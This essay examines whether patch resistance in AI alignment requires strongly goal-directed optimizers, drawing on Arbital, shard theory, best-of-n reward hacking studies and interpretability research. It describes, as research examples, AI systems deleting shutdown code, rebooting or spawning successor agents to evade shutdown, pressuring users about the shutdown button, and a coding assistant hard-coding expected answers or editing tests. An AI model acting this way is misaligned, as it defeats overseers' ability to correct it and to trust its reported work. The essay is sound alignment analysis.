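# Does patch resistance in AI alignment depend on strongly goal-directed optimizers?

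## What patch resistance is and what the objection says

In AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their designers intend, a problem is patch-resistant if it tends to reappear in another form after simple fixes. A patch is a change to an AI system, such as a penalty for a certain action or a batch of corrective training, meant to remove one observed or foreseen kind of bad behaviour. Software developers patch most faults as they turn up. Whether this will also work for very capable AI directly affects how hard alignment is likely to be.

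The term "patch resistance" comes from Arbital, an online encyclopedia for which the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote many articles on alignment in the mid-2010s. His article *Patch resistance* applies the term to difficulties that people foresee in aligning advanced agents. Someone who calls such a difficulty patch-resistant thinks that most simple or naive solutions will fail to resolve it and just regenerate it somewhere else. A deeper solution may still exist.

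Yudkowsky's claim is also a forecast that whatever developers had to patch until it worked at one level of capability will probably break at a much higher level. A patch that holds in a current chatbot is therefore weak evidence against the claim, though a long record of patches holding as systems improved would be stronger evidence.

### The shutdown button

Yudkowsky's main example concerns an AI with a utility function, a rule that assigns a score to every outcome. The AI takes whichever actions it expects to score highest. Suppose the programmers write a shutdown function into its code. When the AI later gains the ability to modify itself, it deletes the function because it can accomplish more of its goals while running than while stopped.

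The programmers patch the utility function so that the AI loses a million points if it removes the shutdown code or stops that code from working. The AI leaves the shutdown code alone and writes new code that reboots the machine after the shutdown completes, so technically it has not prevented the shutdown. The programmers then add the same penalty for continuing to operate after a shutdown. The AI responds by building a separate agent in its environment, which carries on with the AI's goals while the AI itself is technically off.

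Each of these patches works as written, but being off still lowers the AI's score. After each patch, the best remaining plan therefore closely resembles the one the programmers just ruled out. Yudkowsky calls such a plan the nearest unblocked strategy, meaning the permitted plan that serves the same end as a forbidden one and is most like it.

These programmers may just not be very good, but Yudkowsky and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute also ran workshops with mathematicians to look for something better. *Shutdown Buttons and Corrigibility*, an online companion to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recounts some of the attempts. An AI that runs only on its ordinary utility function, U1, will try to keep people away from the shutdown button, since a press lowers its expected U1-score. The natural repair is to add a second utility function, U2, that rewards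 shutting down cleanly, and to combine the two into a function V that equals U1 if nobody has pressed the button and U2 if somebody has.

But V gives the AI a reason to care which of the two functions applies. Suppose it expects 40 points from carrying on and 60 from shutting down. It then gains 20 points if someone presses the button, so it has a reason to frighten the user into pressing it. If the numbers were reversed, it would have a reason to keep the user from pressing it. Rescaling the functions so that the AI expects 50 points either way removes the incentive only temporarily. If one of the AI's projects then goes badly and the expected score from carrying on drops to 45, the AI again has a reason to get the button pressed. The organizers themselves said that nobody at the workshops came up with a really good idea.

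In *The shutdown problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley made the difficulty precise with three theorems. The task is to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. The theorems suggest that agents meeting some innocuous-seeming conditions will often try to prevent or cause the button being pressed, even when they have to give something up to do so.

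All of this concerns idealized agents. The companion text to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* concedes in a footnote that real AI systems do not have utility functions that programmers can set at will, and it compares the exercise to the frictionless planes of a physics textbook. The objection is that trained networks may not resemble the idealized agent closely enough for the lesson to apply to them.

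### Two sources

Yudkowsky traces most alleged cases of patch resistance to one of two sources. The shutdown button illustrates one of them, instrumental convergence, which is the claim that many different goals favour the same means, such as avoiding shutdown. An AI that makes paperclips and an AI that makes diamonds have very different final goals, but both do better with more energy and worse if someone turns them off.

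Arbital's *Instrumental convergence* presents its claim as a default that holds for most goals, though designers might deliberately build an exception. The claim does not require a separate survival drive. People on an aeroplane have all bought tickets because they wanted to get somewhere, not because they have an urge to buy tickets. For the same reason, removing a survival "urge" would not help. The article adds that, as of 2016, machine learning systems were not yet advanced enough that the effect should start to be visible.

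The second source is the complexity of human values. Yudkowsky imagines programmers who want an AI to do good, notice that good outcomes go with happiness and happiness with smiling, and build an AI that produces smiles. The AI proposes to fix people's lips with metal pins. When the programmers redirect it to the brain states that usually underlie smiles, it proposes heroin. When they exclude artificial drugs, it proposes a genetic change that floods the brain with the body's own opiates. When they explain that people should experience events that naturally cause happiness, it proposes to move everyone into a simulated world.

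In this story, each patch still misdescribes the goal. Smiling and wellbeing go together in ordinary life, but the state of the world with the most smiling is far from the one with the most wellbeing, and the same is true of each revised target. Arbital's *Complexity of value* argues that no short description of the goal is adequate, because people value many separate things that no simple rule generates. The article borrows a list of them from the philosopher William Frankena, which runs from health and knowledge to freedom, friendship and adventure. Such values may also be fragile, so that omitting a small part of the description loses all the value. If a full specification of worthwhile happiness took 1,000 bytes, an AI with 950 of them might achieve none of the value, for instance because the missing 50 encoded the requirement that someone be conscious to enjoy it. The article offers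 these figures as an illustration, and fragility in particular is a conjecture.

The smile example, like the shutdown button example, depends on a system that maximizes its score. A system that optimizes less strongly, with the same crude measure of happiness, might tell jokes and never use the pins.

### Trained networks, and acting from habit

Modern AI systems are not built the way these examples suggest. A neural network consists of layers of simple processing units, and what it does depends on the strengths of the connections between them, called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than a hundred independent experts, describes how developers set these weights. In pretraining, they feed the network billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights to improve its performance.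 For a language model, the basic task is to predict the next word. This produces a base model with broad knowledge that is not specialized for any particular use.

Developers then fine-tune the network, training it further on a smaller set of examples chosen for some purpose. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards the network for desirable outputs and penalizes it for undesirable ones. The reward may come from human judgments or from an automatic check, such as whether a piece of code works. The weights shift towards whatever earned reward, which may not be what the designers had in mind. Reward hacking means earning a high training reward or test score in a way the designers did not intend.

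No one writes down a goal for the model to maximize, so a developer who finds a fault has no utility function to add a penalty to. Instead, the developer usually trains the model further on examples of the fault, adds an instruction to the text it receives, or adds a filter that checks its inputs and outputs.

The effect of such a patch may depend on how the network picks its actions. A chess program that looks many moves ahead is a consequentialist, meaning that it chooses actions by their expected results. This sense of the word is unrelated to the ethical theory. The program chooses by search, generating several options and keeping those that score best by some criterion. A network that has learned the video game Pong may work differently. Arbital's *Consequentialist cognition* points out that it might have no model of what happens if it moves the paddle, and might simply repeat what won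 before. The article's other example is a rat that has learned a maze and repeats a series of turns that once led to food.

The two kinds of system can behave alike as long as their surroundings stay the same. But if someone bricks up a corridor of the maze, a planner works out another route to the food, while a rat that has only memorized a series of turns runs into the bricks.

### The objection in steps

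If a patch is like the bricked-up corridor, it matters a great deal whether trained networks are planners. Those who raise the objection think the networks mostly are not. They see a network as largely a collection of contextual heuristics, which are learned rules or habits that influence behaviour only in situations like those in which training reinforced them. Shard theory is the best-known version of this view. Similar doubts are nearly as old as the term. In the comments on Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano suggested that AI researchers might dismiss the problem because they did not expect sophisticated systems to pursue explicitly represented goals.

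The argument runs as follows:

1. Patches fail because something searches for substitutes for the behaviour that the patch blocks.
2. Trained networks are mostly contextual heuristics and do little search of that kind.
3. So patches to trained networks should hold.

Both premises are open to dispute. The second is partly a matter of degree, as the words "mostly" and "little" show. It denies that systems are highly goal-directed, where goal-directedness is the degree to which a system uses its abilities to pursue a goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider a version of the heuristics view as a reason to doubt that future general AI would seek power. They reply that how a network learns does not determine how it operates afterwards. Habit-forming reinforcement learning can still produce a network that plans internally, and because planning is such a flexible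 way to solve problems, they expect very capable systems to do it. They add that heuristics survive training because they are useful, so even a system made only of heuristics could have harmful habits that serve its goals.

The textbook *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) makes the same point about planning, that searching for an answer can work better than memorizing one for each situation when a model has to give good outputs across a wide variety of inputs. These arguments are about what training could favour, and they do not show how much search any given network performs. But some of the search in current products is easy to observe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes reasoning systems that break a problem into steps and compare alternative answers, and agents in which additional software helps a model to plan and pursue goals. The whole system might therefore search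 even if the underlying network does not.

The nearest unblocked strategy also appears in accounts of trained networks. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) describes a hypothetical network that has learned both to be honest and to make as much money as possible. If its idea of honesty differs even slightly from ours, it will probably count some money-making strategies as honest that we would not. No programmer wrote a utility function for this network, but the example assumes that it can generate and pursue a wide range of novel strategies, which contradicts the second premise.

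The first premise is weaker than it looks. The conclusion follows only if search is the sole cause of patch failure, or at least the only common one. If there are other common causes, a patch could still fail on a network that never searches. Yudkowsky's own article describes a case of failure without search. Before researchers had causal models, they tried to capture in formal logic how a burglar alarm points to a burglar unless there has just been an earthquake. Each repair to the rules required more special cases, without end. Those programs had no goal that a repair could frustrate. Their rules had the wrong structure for the problem, and the trouble went away when someone found a better one. Arbital also gives a hypothetical example of an early chess program, bad at planning, that keeps moving its queen to the right edge of the board for strange reasons. If the programmers forbid that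 move, the queen may well go to the left edge for the same reasons.

Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured an example in six small language models of at most 1.7 billion parameters. When an AI agent issues a faulty command, the surrounding software normally records the command with its error message and asks the model to continue. Across a fixed set of four candidate commands, the probability of issuing the failed command rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Explicitly instructing the models not to repeat a failed command had little effect. About 83% of the increase came from the presence of the command's text, which the models tend to copy. When Gumaan replaced the text with a short description of the failure, the models' most likely next output was never an exact repeat in the test cases.

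These models are tiny by current standards, and they show the old fault persisting rather than displacement, in which one bad behaviour increases after another that served the same end has been blocked. Still, the instruction was a patch that failed, and copying explains the failure without any search for a way around the instruction.

Whether a system searches for substitutes when a patch blocks it is a separate question from how well a correction generalizes to cases the developers did not include in it. A network that does no searching can still refuse a dangerous request in one wording and grant it in another. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reports that users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or splitting it into smaller steps. In those cases the user does the searching. A correction could also generalize well in a system that does search. If developers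 managed to correct a planner's goal, and not just one of its means, the planner would lose its reason for all the related strategies at once. An experiment in which a network makes no attempt to get around a ban therefore does not show whether the ban covers paraphrases of the banned request.

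## How a blocked search finds a substitute

Yudkowsky's own account of how a system replaces a blocked plan with a similar one, in Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, requires a weaker condition than strong goal-directedness. The objection assumes that only strongly goal-directed systems will make this substitution.

### A penalty and the next-best plan

Yudkowsky describes the process in rounds. In round i, the AI has a utility function, Uᵢ, and Xᵢ is the highest-scoring plan it can think of. The programmers see that Xᵢ is bad, write a penalty, Pᵢ, to cover whatever was bad about it, and add the penalty to Uᵢ to get Uᵢ₊₁. The AI settles on another plan that looks acceptable, so the patch seems to have worked. Later the AI becomes more capable and can think of more plans. One of them, Xᵢ₊₁, is very similar to Xᵢ but falls just outside the penalty, and it now scores highest. The programmers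 then need another penalty, which starts the next round.

His example resembles the story about smiles. An AI with the goal of human happiness starts by telling jokes and helping landladies take out the garbage, but with more computing power it begins to plan how to give people heroin. The programmers add a 100-point penalty for giving people heroin, and after its next improvement the AI turns to cocaine. As they widen the ban, it considers using outside machines, then paying humans, then running an advertising campaign for voluntary heroin use. When they penalize the campaign, it goes back to helping with the garbage. The problem seems solved, but once the AI is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it thinks of using the brain's own opiates.

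Suppose that in one round, jokes score 10 and heroin scores 90. The penalty lowers heroin's score to −10, so the AI chooses jokes. Cocaine would score 88, but the AI has not thought of it yet. Once it does, it chooses cocaine. It is repeating the same calculation with one score changed, not specifically trying to get around the penalty. Developers who test the AI before it thinks of cocaine will find nothing wrong.

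In this example, the original plan scores high because it floods the brain with pleasure. Most other plans that do this also score high, so the substitute resembles the original. The word "nearest" can mislead, because no step in the calculation measures how similar two plans are. If no remaining plan flooded the brain with pleasure, the next-best one might be quite different, and it might be harmless.

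### When to expect it

One of the three conditions under which Yudkowsky expects the problem to recur is that the AI is a consequentialist "or is conducting some other search", so that when a patch blocks X, the search may find a similar X′ that meets the criterion that had favoured X. The objection addresses only consequentialists. A system that generates several options and keeps whichever scores best can also meet this condition, even if it has no long-term goals or model of the future.

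Wahi (2026) makes a similar point about language models in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*. A procedure that merely keeps high-scoring outputs can concentrate on the scorer's mistakes, even if nothing in the procedure represents those mistakes. In one commercial system that Wahi describes, a judge model scored another model's work, and an optimization process revised that model's standing instructions to raise its scores. One revision raised the pass rate for the model's reasoning from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge favoured, but the model became no more precise at its actual task of identifying defects.

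Yudkowsky seems to have meant the broader wording. In the comments under his article, Christiano wrote that nobody was likely to build a system that maximizes something subject to a list of ad hoc exceptions, because the design looks doomed. Yudkowsky thought that advanced agents would be consequentialists or would maximize something over a rich space of options, and he suggested that this was their real disagreement. He guessed that Christiano thought otherwise because of approval-directed agents, which take the actions their overseer would rate most highly. Yudkowsky bet that these too would turn out to maximize something once someone worked out the details. He then promised to state in the article that the problem can come from bounded maximizing, which means picking the best of the limited options a system can consider.

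The search must also cover a domain too complicated for the designers to describe every plan close to the one they want to exclude. Tic-tac-toe is simple enough that if an AI's utility function penalizes playing in the centre, the designers can confirm that none of the other eight squares offers the same strategic advantage. Nobody can list all the chemicals, machines and business arrangements that could substitute for heroin. Designers may not even know everything their own system makes possible. *AI Finds A Way* (2026), which recounts anecdotes of AI systems finding unintended solutions, mentions simulated agents that exploited bugs in a physics engine to "surf" on boxes. A list of forbidden moves would probably have omitted this one, since the simulated physics was not supposed to allow it.

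Finally, the AI must lack an exact criterion for what the designers value in that domain. Chess is too complicated for anyone to list all the good moves, but the rules define a win exactly, so a chess program can search as deeply as its hardware allows and nobody will have to patch its definition of winning. Deeper search for "happiness" gives worse results because the AI's definition of happiness is wrong.

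People meet these conditions too, and Yudkowsky offers their behaviour as evidence. When a law bans a profitable practice and businesses expect no trouble for obeying only its letter, they very often switch to a similar practice that is barely legal. *Platform Adaptation Under Governance Interventions* (2026) describes the same pattern on online platforms under the name "adjacent substitution". Managers see the targeted behaviour decline, but the sellers or reviewers responsible for it pursue the same objective in a way the new rule still allows.

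Yudkowsky grants that people obeying laws are a poor analogy for mathematical algorithms. But people find loopholes even though they are far from ideal maximizers, acting from habit much of the time and weighing only a few options. That counts against the idea that substitution requires extreme goal-directedness. It doesn't show that a system with no goals would do the same, because the sellers in these cases know what they want.

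### A toy model

If a modest amount of search can be enough to find a substitute, how much does it take to defeat a good patch? A toy model with invented numbers can illustrate how a few quantities interact, but it doesn't estimate the risk from any real system.

Suppose a system considers N plans, drawn independently of one another, and carries out the one with the highest score. Each plan has a probability p of being bad and yet outscoring every acceptable plan. A patch catches a share c of such plans and removes them. Any single draw is then an uncaught bad plan with probability p(1 − c), and the chance that the N plans include at least one of these is

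1 − (1 − p(1 − c))ᴺ

If such a plan exists, the system picks it or a similar one. The table shows the chance that one exists when p is 0.0001, or one plan in 10,000.

| Share of bad plans the patch catches | N = 100 | N = 10,000 | N = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 1% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 99% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% |

The 99% patch allows one bad decision in 10,000 when a system compares 100 plans, but it fails more often than not when the system compares a million. Failure becomes likely near N = 1/(p(1 − c)), the number of draws that contains one uncaught bad plan on average. That is a million for the 99% patch and 100 million for the 99.99% patch. Cutting the patch's misses by a factor of 100 therefore lets the system search only 100 times as many plans at the same risk. Only a patch with no misses, which designers can write for tic-tac-toe,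 works at every N.

Best-of-n sampling is the closest thing to this model in current practice. A language model writes n answers to a question, a reward model (a separate network trained to predict how good an answer is) scores them, and the system returns the answer with the highest score. The reward model makes mistakes, and the more answers the system compares, the more likely it is that the winner scored highest because the reward model overestimated it. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

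In one of their experiments, they generated 60,000 responses to a single prompt and built a scorer that was accurate except among the responses it rated highest, where a higher score went with lower true quality. As best-of-n drew more responses, the true quality of the one it chose rose and then fell. Even when the faulty group was only the top 5% of responses, a gentler selection rule did about 10% better than best-of-n from around 50 draws onwards. Trouble would be expected at roughly that point, since 50 draws have a 92% chance of including at least one response from the top 5%.

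### What each side would dispute

People who expect patches to fail would say that c, the share of bad plans a patch catches, doesn't stay fixed as the search grows. Developers write a patch for the plans they have already seen, and a larger search finds different ones. If the patch caught only 90% of the bad plans that a large search finds, trouble would start near 100,000 plans instead of a million.

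Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, observed something similar in a reward model. They used best-of-n with a three-billion-parameter language model and measured how often the chosen answer was correct. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning questions, accuracy peaked at 17.3% and had fallen to 1.7% when n reached 512. On grade-school mathematics, it fell only from 79.3% to 71.5%. Their explanation is that the reward model judges typical answers fairly well, but a larger n brings in more untypical ones, some of which score highly for irrelevant features. The experiment tested a reward model, not a patch, but many patches are also trained classifiers, and I see no obvious reason why those would cope better with unfamiliar cases.

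The same side would also reject the assumption that the draws are independent. A planner that finds a promising but forbidden plan can try variations on it instead of starting again at random. Some of those variations are likely to fall just outside what the patch forbids, so the planner may need far fewer than a million tries.

Optimists would argue that bad plans could be much rarer than one in 10,000, because a system's learned values may influence which plans occur to it. If p were one in a billion, the 99% patch would hold until N reached about 100 billion. They would also doubt that the bad plans outscore the acceptable ones, since a system that scores plans by roughly the right values may give a terrible plan a very low score however many plans it compares.

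Work on best-of-n gives them some support. Under the conditions that Khalaf and colleagues assume, true quality can rise and then fall as n grows, but it can also rise throughout, fall throughout, or fall and then rise. Which of these happens depends on more than whether the scorer is imperfect. In a simple case from Wahi, a flawed scorer does no harm because it overrates every answer by the same amount and so still ranks them correctly. Harm requires errors that favour bad plans over good ones, and the toy model assumes such errors.

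Realistic systems, like people, may make their final choice among two or three plans rather than a million, but that doesn't mean the search was small. If an earlier stage of reasoning produced a thousand ideas and discarded all but three by the same flawed standard, then N, the number of options searched, was a thousand.

### Restricting the search

Since a better patch only postpones the problem in this model, another option is to limit how far the search can go. Yudkowsky himself draws this conclusion and wants AI systems to search within conservative categories of plans that the designers have actively approved, rather than among all conceivable plans except those on a forbidden list.

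Yu and colleagues tested a remedy somewhat like this. They trained a second network to predict the reward model's internal response to typical answers. When its prediction was badly off, they treated the answer as unfamiliar and lowered the answer's score, so they did not have to specify any particular kind of bad answer. With this penalty, accuracy at 512 answers was 81.1% on the grade-school problems and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. When they ignored the reward model and chose the most familiar answer, accuracy on BigBench-Hard was 22.1%. They had trained the second network only on grade-school mathematics, so the correction carried over to quite different questions.

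Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a more formal version called a quantilizer, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarizes. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution of actions, such as one that weights each action by how likely a human would be to take it. It ranks the actions by expected utility and picks one at random from, for example, the top 10% or 1%. Taylor proved that a top-10% quantilizer's expected cost is at most 10 times that of drawing from the base distribution, and a top-1% quantilizer's is at most 100 times.

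A quantilizer that chooses at random from the top 1% of actions can make any given action at most 100 times as likely as it was under the base distribution. In the toy model with the 99% patch, one draw in a million is an uncaught bad plan, so this quantilizer would pick one at most once in 10,000 decisions. A system that takes the best of 100 plans has the same risk. However, the quantilizer also passes up most of the unusually good plans. Its safety depends heavily on the base distribution, and MIRI notes that ordinary quantilizers do badly in repeated games.

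### Systems that do not compare options

All of these remedies require a search to restrict. A lookup table, at the other extreme, pairs each situation with a single fixed response. Replacing one response with "do nothing" leaves every other entry unchanged. The table doesn't record what the deleted response was for, so removing it creates no pressure towards another response with the same effect.

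A trained network, by contrast, usually gives some probability to several responses. Suppose it produces response A 60% of the time, B 30% and C 10%, and a patch removes A. If the others keep their proportions, B rises to 75% and C to 25%. B replaces A as the most common response only because training had already made it the second most likely, regardless of whether it achieves what A achieved.

B could still be as bad as A if the same flaw in training produced both, as with the early chess program that threw its queen to one edge of the board and then the other. An observer might easily mistake this for displacement. One way to tell the difference is to give the system more time or computing power, because a planner may then find new substitutes, which a table of reactions cannot do.

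A system that never compares options can also fail if people use it often enough. In the toy model, a system that carries out the first plan it draws has N = 1. With the 99% patch, it carries out the kind of bad plan that the model counts about once in a million decisions. Over a million decisions, the chance of at least one such failure is 63%, the same figure as before, because the formula is the same. But this system makes about one bad decision in that time, compared with about 632,000 for a system that compares a million plans before each decision. The lower rate is a large improvement for less serious faults, but it may be little comfort if a single failure would be a catastrophe.

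*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic of repeated use to real models. It estimates how likely a model is to give, for example, instructions for making a dangerous chemical at least once across many queries. The formula has the same form as the toy model's, except that each query has its own probability of drawing out the bad behaviour. Many queries that the models almost always refused still had a small chance of drawing it out, and much of the risk often came from the few queries with the highest probabilities. For this kind of misuse, forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on only 900, came within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time.

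This unevenness also matters for systems that search. An average p of one in 10,000 might mean that p is one in ten in a thousandth of all situations and zero in the rest. With the 99% patch, trouble would then start at about 1,000 plans in those rare situations, and no amount of search would turn up a bad plan in the others. A developer who measured only the average would expect trouble to start at about a million plans in every situation.

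### Which source of patch resistance needs search

Instrumental convergence, one of Yudkowsky's two sources of patch resistance, depends on search almost by definition. Arbital defines it as a claim about the best strategies for most simple goals, so we can use it to predict a system's behavior only to the extent that the system selects strategies by how well they work. Yudkowsky expects convergence to strengthen as agents get better at this, just as two very strong chess engines are more likely to solve a problem the same way than two weak ones, which have individual quirks.

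Arbital contrasts wanting to travel with an imaginary urge to buy plane tickets, which would operate even with nowhere to go. A network might likewise avoid shutdown out of habit, perhaps because it learned from stories in which machines plead for their lives. If training removed that habit, there would be no underlying goal for which the network needed another way to stay on. Shutdown resistance in a test is therefore not enough to conclude that instrumental convergence is the cause, or that a patch would fail.

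The complexity of human values causes trouble even without search. Yudkowsky's example is "poisonous", a single word for a set of molecules with an extremely complicated shape. Suppose a network learns from labelled examples to tell safe substances from poisonous ones, and misjudges one in 10,000. The developers correct the mistakes they find, but the network makes new ones on new substances. They never finish patching, even though nothing in the network is searching for a way around the patches.

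Suppose another system uses this network to choose a sweetener. It searches a million substances and picks the sweetest one that the network rates as safe. If the error rate is the same among these candidates, the network will misjudge about 100 of them. If the sweetest candidate is a poison that the network rated as safe, the system will choose it every time, even though ordinary use would hardly ever have involved that substance. This is also why the AI in Yudkowsky's stories reaches a new extreme after each correction. A system that maximizes picks whatever scores highest on the simple concept it has been given.

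Yudkowsky allows for one patch that would deal with all of this. If an AI had a concept of "low-value" that covered everything people would in fact consider low in value, its designers could rule out the whole family by telling it to avoid low-value plans. He thinks a set of labelled examples is unlikely to convey such a concept, because the examples would leave too many of its dimensions unspecified. That claim is about what a system can learn from examples, so its truth doesn't depend on whether the system searches.

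## The view that networks are bundles of contextual heuristics

The objection needs an account of how a network could behave competently without pursuing a single goal, and shard theory offers one. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022 to explain human values. They think values consist of shards, which past reinforcement has formed and which influence decisions when the context activates them. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a short summary by the Center for Human-Compatible AI, where Turner was a postdoc, gives the example of someone whose brain registers a reward when a friend smiles. The brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the reward, such as deciding to tell a joke, so they have more influence in similar situations.

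### How a shard forms

Pope and Turner's main example is a baby who drinks juice. The taste of sugar activates the brain's reward circuitry, and the brain strengthens the computations that were active just beforehand. These amount to "if there is juice in front of me, grab it and drink it". At this stage the juice shard is little more than a reflex, and it does nothing when no juice is in view.

Meanwhile, the baby is learning to predict its surroundings, which gives it a rough model of the room. One day it turns around, sees juice and drinks it. Because turning around led to the reward, the brain also strengthens that movement for situations where the baby's model places juice behind it. After many such events, the shard responds to juice in the baby's model of the world as well as juice the baby can see. The shard may come to favour any movement that the baby predicts will bring juice into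 view, which is a crude kind of planning.

Other rewards form other shards, such as one for the company of adults, and shards can conflict. A baby that kept turning back and forth between the juice and a friendly adult would get neither, so learning also favours a planner that settles on one coherent plan. Pope and Turner describe the active shards as bidding for plans. The juice shard makes the baby more likely to choose plans that its model predicts will lead to juice, and the adult shard does the same for company. Pope and Turner estimate that most shards are optimizers only to the extent that a bacterium or a thermostat is.

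In this account the baby comes to want juice, not reward. Pope thinks AI training works similarly. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, he compared the human brain to a language model, since both learn mostly by predicting what comes next and only a little from reward. As part of a wider case for optimism, he also argued that goals are products of training. GPT-4's developers trained it to reduce its prediction errors, but that doesn't mean GPT-4 has the goal of reducing them.

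### Weakening a shard and blocking a plan

Suppose a coding assistant has one shard that formed when its programs passed automatic tests and another that formed when users were satisfied. It considers three plans, and each shard can add points to a plan or subtract them. The numbers are invented, and adding them up is an assumption, because shard theory doesn't specify how a planner combines the shards' bids.

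| Plan | Test shard | User shard | Total | Total with the test shard halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Write code that works | 4 | 4 | 8 | 6 |
| Type in the expected answers | 12 | −2 | 10 | 4 |
| Edit the tests | 12 | −3 | 9 | 3 |

At first the assistant types in the expected answers, which is reward hacking. If the developers forbid only that plan, the assistant edits the tests, because that plan has the highest remaining total, 9. Editing the tests is a nearest unblocked strategy. It appears even though the system has no overall goal, because the test shard favours any plan that leads to passing tests.

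If the developers instead train the assistant until the test shard is half as strong, both kinds of cheating score lower than honest work. They could also get this result by doubling the strength of the user shard and leaving the test shard unchanged. Honest work would then score 12, and the two kinds of cheating would score 8 and 6.

Shard theory therefore supports the objection for patches that weaken a shard, but not for patches that only block a behavior. If a parent moves the juice to a high shelf, a child who wants it may drag a chair over to reach it, but a child who has lost the taste for juice won't. Weakening a shard, unlike adding the penalties in Yudkowsky's shutdown example, reduces the drive that would generate substitute behaviors. The other shards formed around other rewards, so they would not push the network to rebuild the lost one.

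Shards may still favour the same behaviour for different reasons. If the coding assistant were switched off, it could neither pass tests nor satisfy users, so any shard that favours plans by their predicted results might bid against shutdown. If developers weakened one such shard, the others would remain. Instrumental convergence could therefore occur among the shards of a single system.

Pope also gives a reason to expect a small p in the toy model of search. In the interview he said that people's values influence which plans occur to them. Someone wondering how to get their mother out of a burning building thinks first of firefighters, not of an explosion that throws her body clear.

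All of this assumes that developers can find a shard and change its strength. Shard theory has no precise definition of a shard and no procedure for locating one in a network. A network might also have no separable shards, if each reward slightly adjusted one large, tangled mechanism.

### The mouse and the cheese

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer, Turner and colleagues (2023) looked for shards in a real network, which other researchers had trained to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network had 3.5 million parameters, which is very small by current standards, and no memory from one step to the next. During training, the cheese was always in the five-by-five region at the top right of the maze. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes ignored it and went to the top right.

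The team examined about 5,000 mazes in which the routes to the cheese and to the corner split. A statistical model based on three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing that it would. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese was one of the three, and it helped predict the outcome even after the team accounted for the length of the walk. A system whose only goal was to reach the cheese quickly would respond only to the length of the walk. A shard that nearby cheese activates could produce this pattern, and Turner had proposed testing for the effect before the project began.

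However, in an online post also called *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network*, the team reported that the mouse was more likely to choose the cheese when the fork was farther from the top-right corner, all else being equal. They had expected the opposite and could not fully explain the result.

The researchers then looked at the network's activity about halfway through, which consists of 128 channels, each a 16-by-16 grid of numbers that roughly maps the maze. Eleven of them tracked the cheese's position. When the team set a single number in channel 55 to a high value, the mouse often went to the corresponding part of the maze, though it was harder to steer to some places than others. Editing all eleven channels worked slightly better, and moving the cheese itself worked better still, so the network probably had other cheese-tracking mechanisms that the team had not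 found.

The attempts to remove cheese-seeking matter more for the question of patches. Setting channel 55 to zero weakened the behavior reliably but only slightly. The team had more success with a "cheese vector", the difference between the network's activity with the cheese in the maze and its activity without it. When they subtracted this vector, the mouse ignored the cheese most of the time and headed for the top right. They had not retrained the network, and they wondered whether something equally simple could remove deception from sophisticated models.

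This looks like an unwanted shard losing its influence while another takes over. But the mazes contain no loops, so each has only one direct route to the cheese. Even a network strongly directed toward reaching the cheese would have had no other route to take.

It's also unclear whether the team changed the network's goal. Subtracting the vector often had the same effect as removing the cheese from the maze, and channel 55 may only hold the network's estimate of where the cheese is. Falsifying that estimate would send even a perfect planner to the wrong place.

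### Heuristics in language models

Later work on much larger networks gives better evidence that they compute by heuristics, at least in arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined how four language models answer problems such as 226 − 68. In Llama3-8B, one neuron responds when the answer to a subtraction lies between 150 and 180, and slightly raises the probability of those numbers. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number. No single neuron works out the answer, but their small contributions add up to 158. The researchers classified 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation as heuristics of this sort.

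They also removed heuristics, much as a developer might try to remove an unwanted behaviour. When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy on the problems where that heuristic applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%. Accuracy did not fall further partly because each answer relies on several unrelated heuristics, and the remaining ones still contributed to the right answer. Switching off neurons from several relevant heuristics at once did far more damage. In the model Pythia-6.9B, switching off 25 neurons per layer was enough to bring accuracy close to zero.

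If a harmful behaviour had the same structure, a patch aimed at one heuristic would leave much of the behaviour in place, even though nothing had searched for a replacement. This would be an easier problem than the one Yudkowsky describes, because the other heuristics would already exist when the developers started patching, and the developers could in principle find them all and remove them together.

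Some contextual heuristics work for more than one kind of input. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama-3 models the same sums as symbols, as Python code and as word problems, and found that the models used a compact set of neurons for all three. When a model solved a sum in one format but not in another, copying the activity of the shared neurons from the successful attempt into the failed one usually corrected the error, and did so more than 97% of the time for addition and subtraction. The models had the right heuristics but didn't activate them properly in every format. A patch to the shared neurons might therefore work in all three formats, while a patch that changed only what activates them in one format might not carry over to the others.

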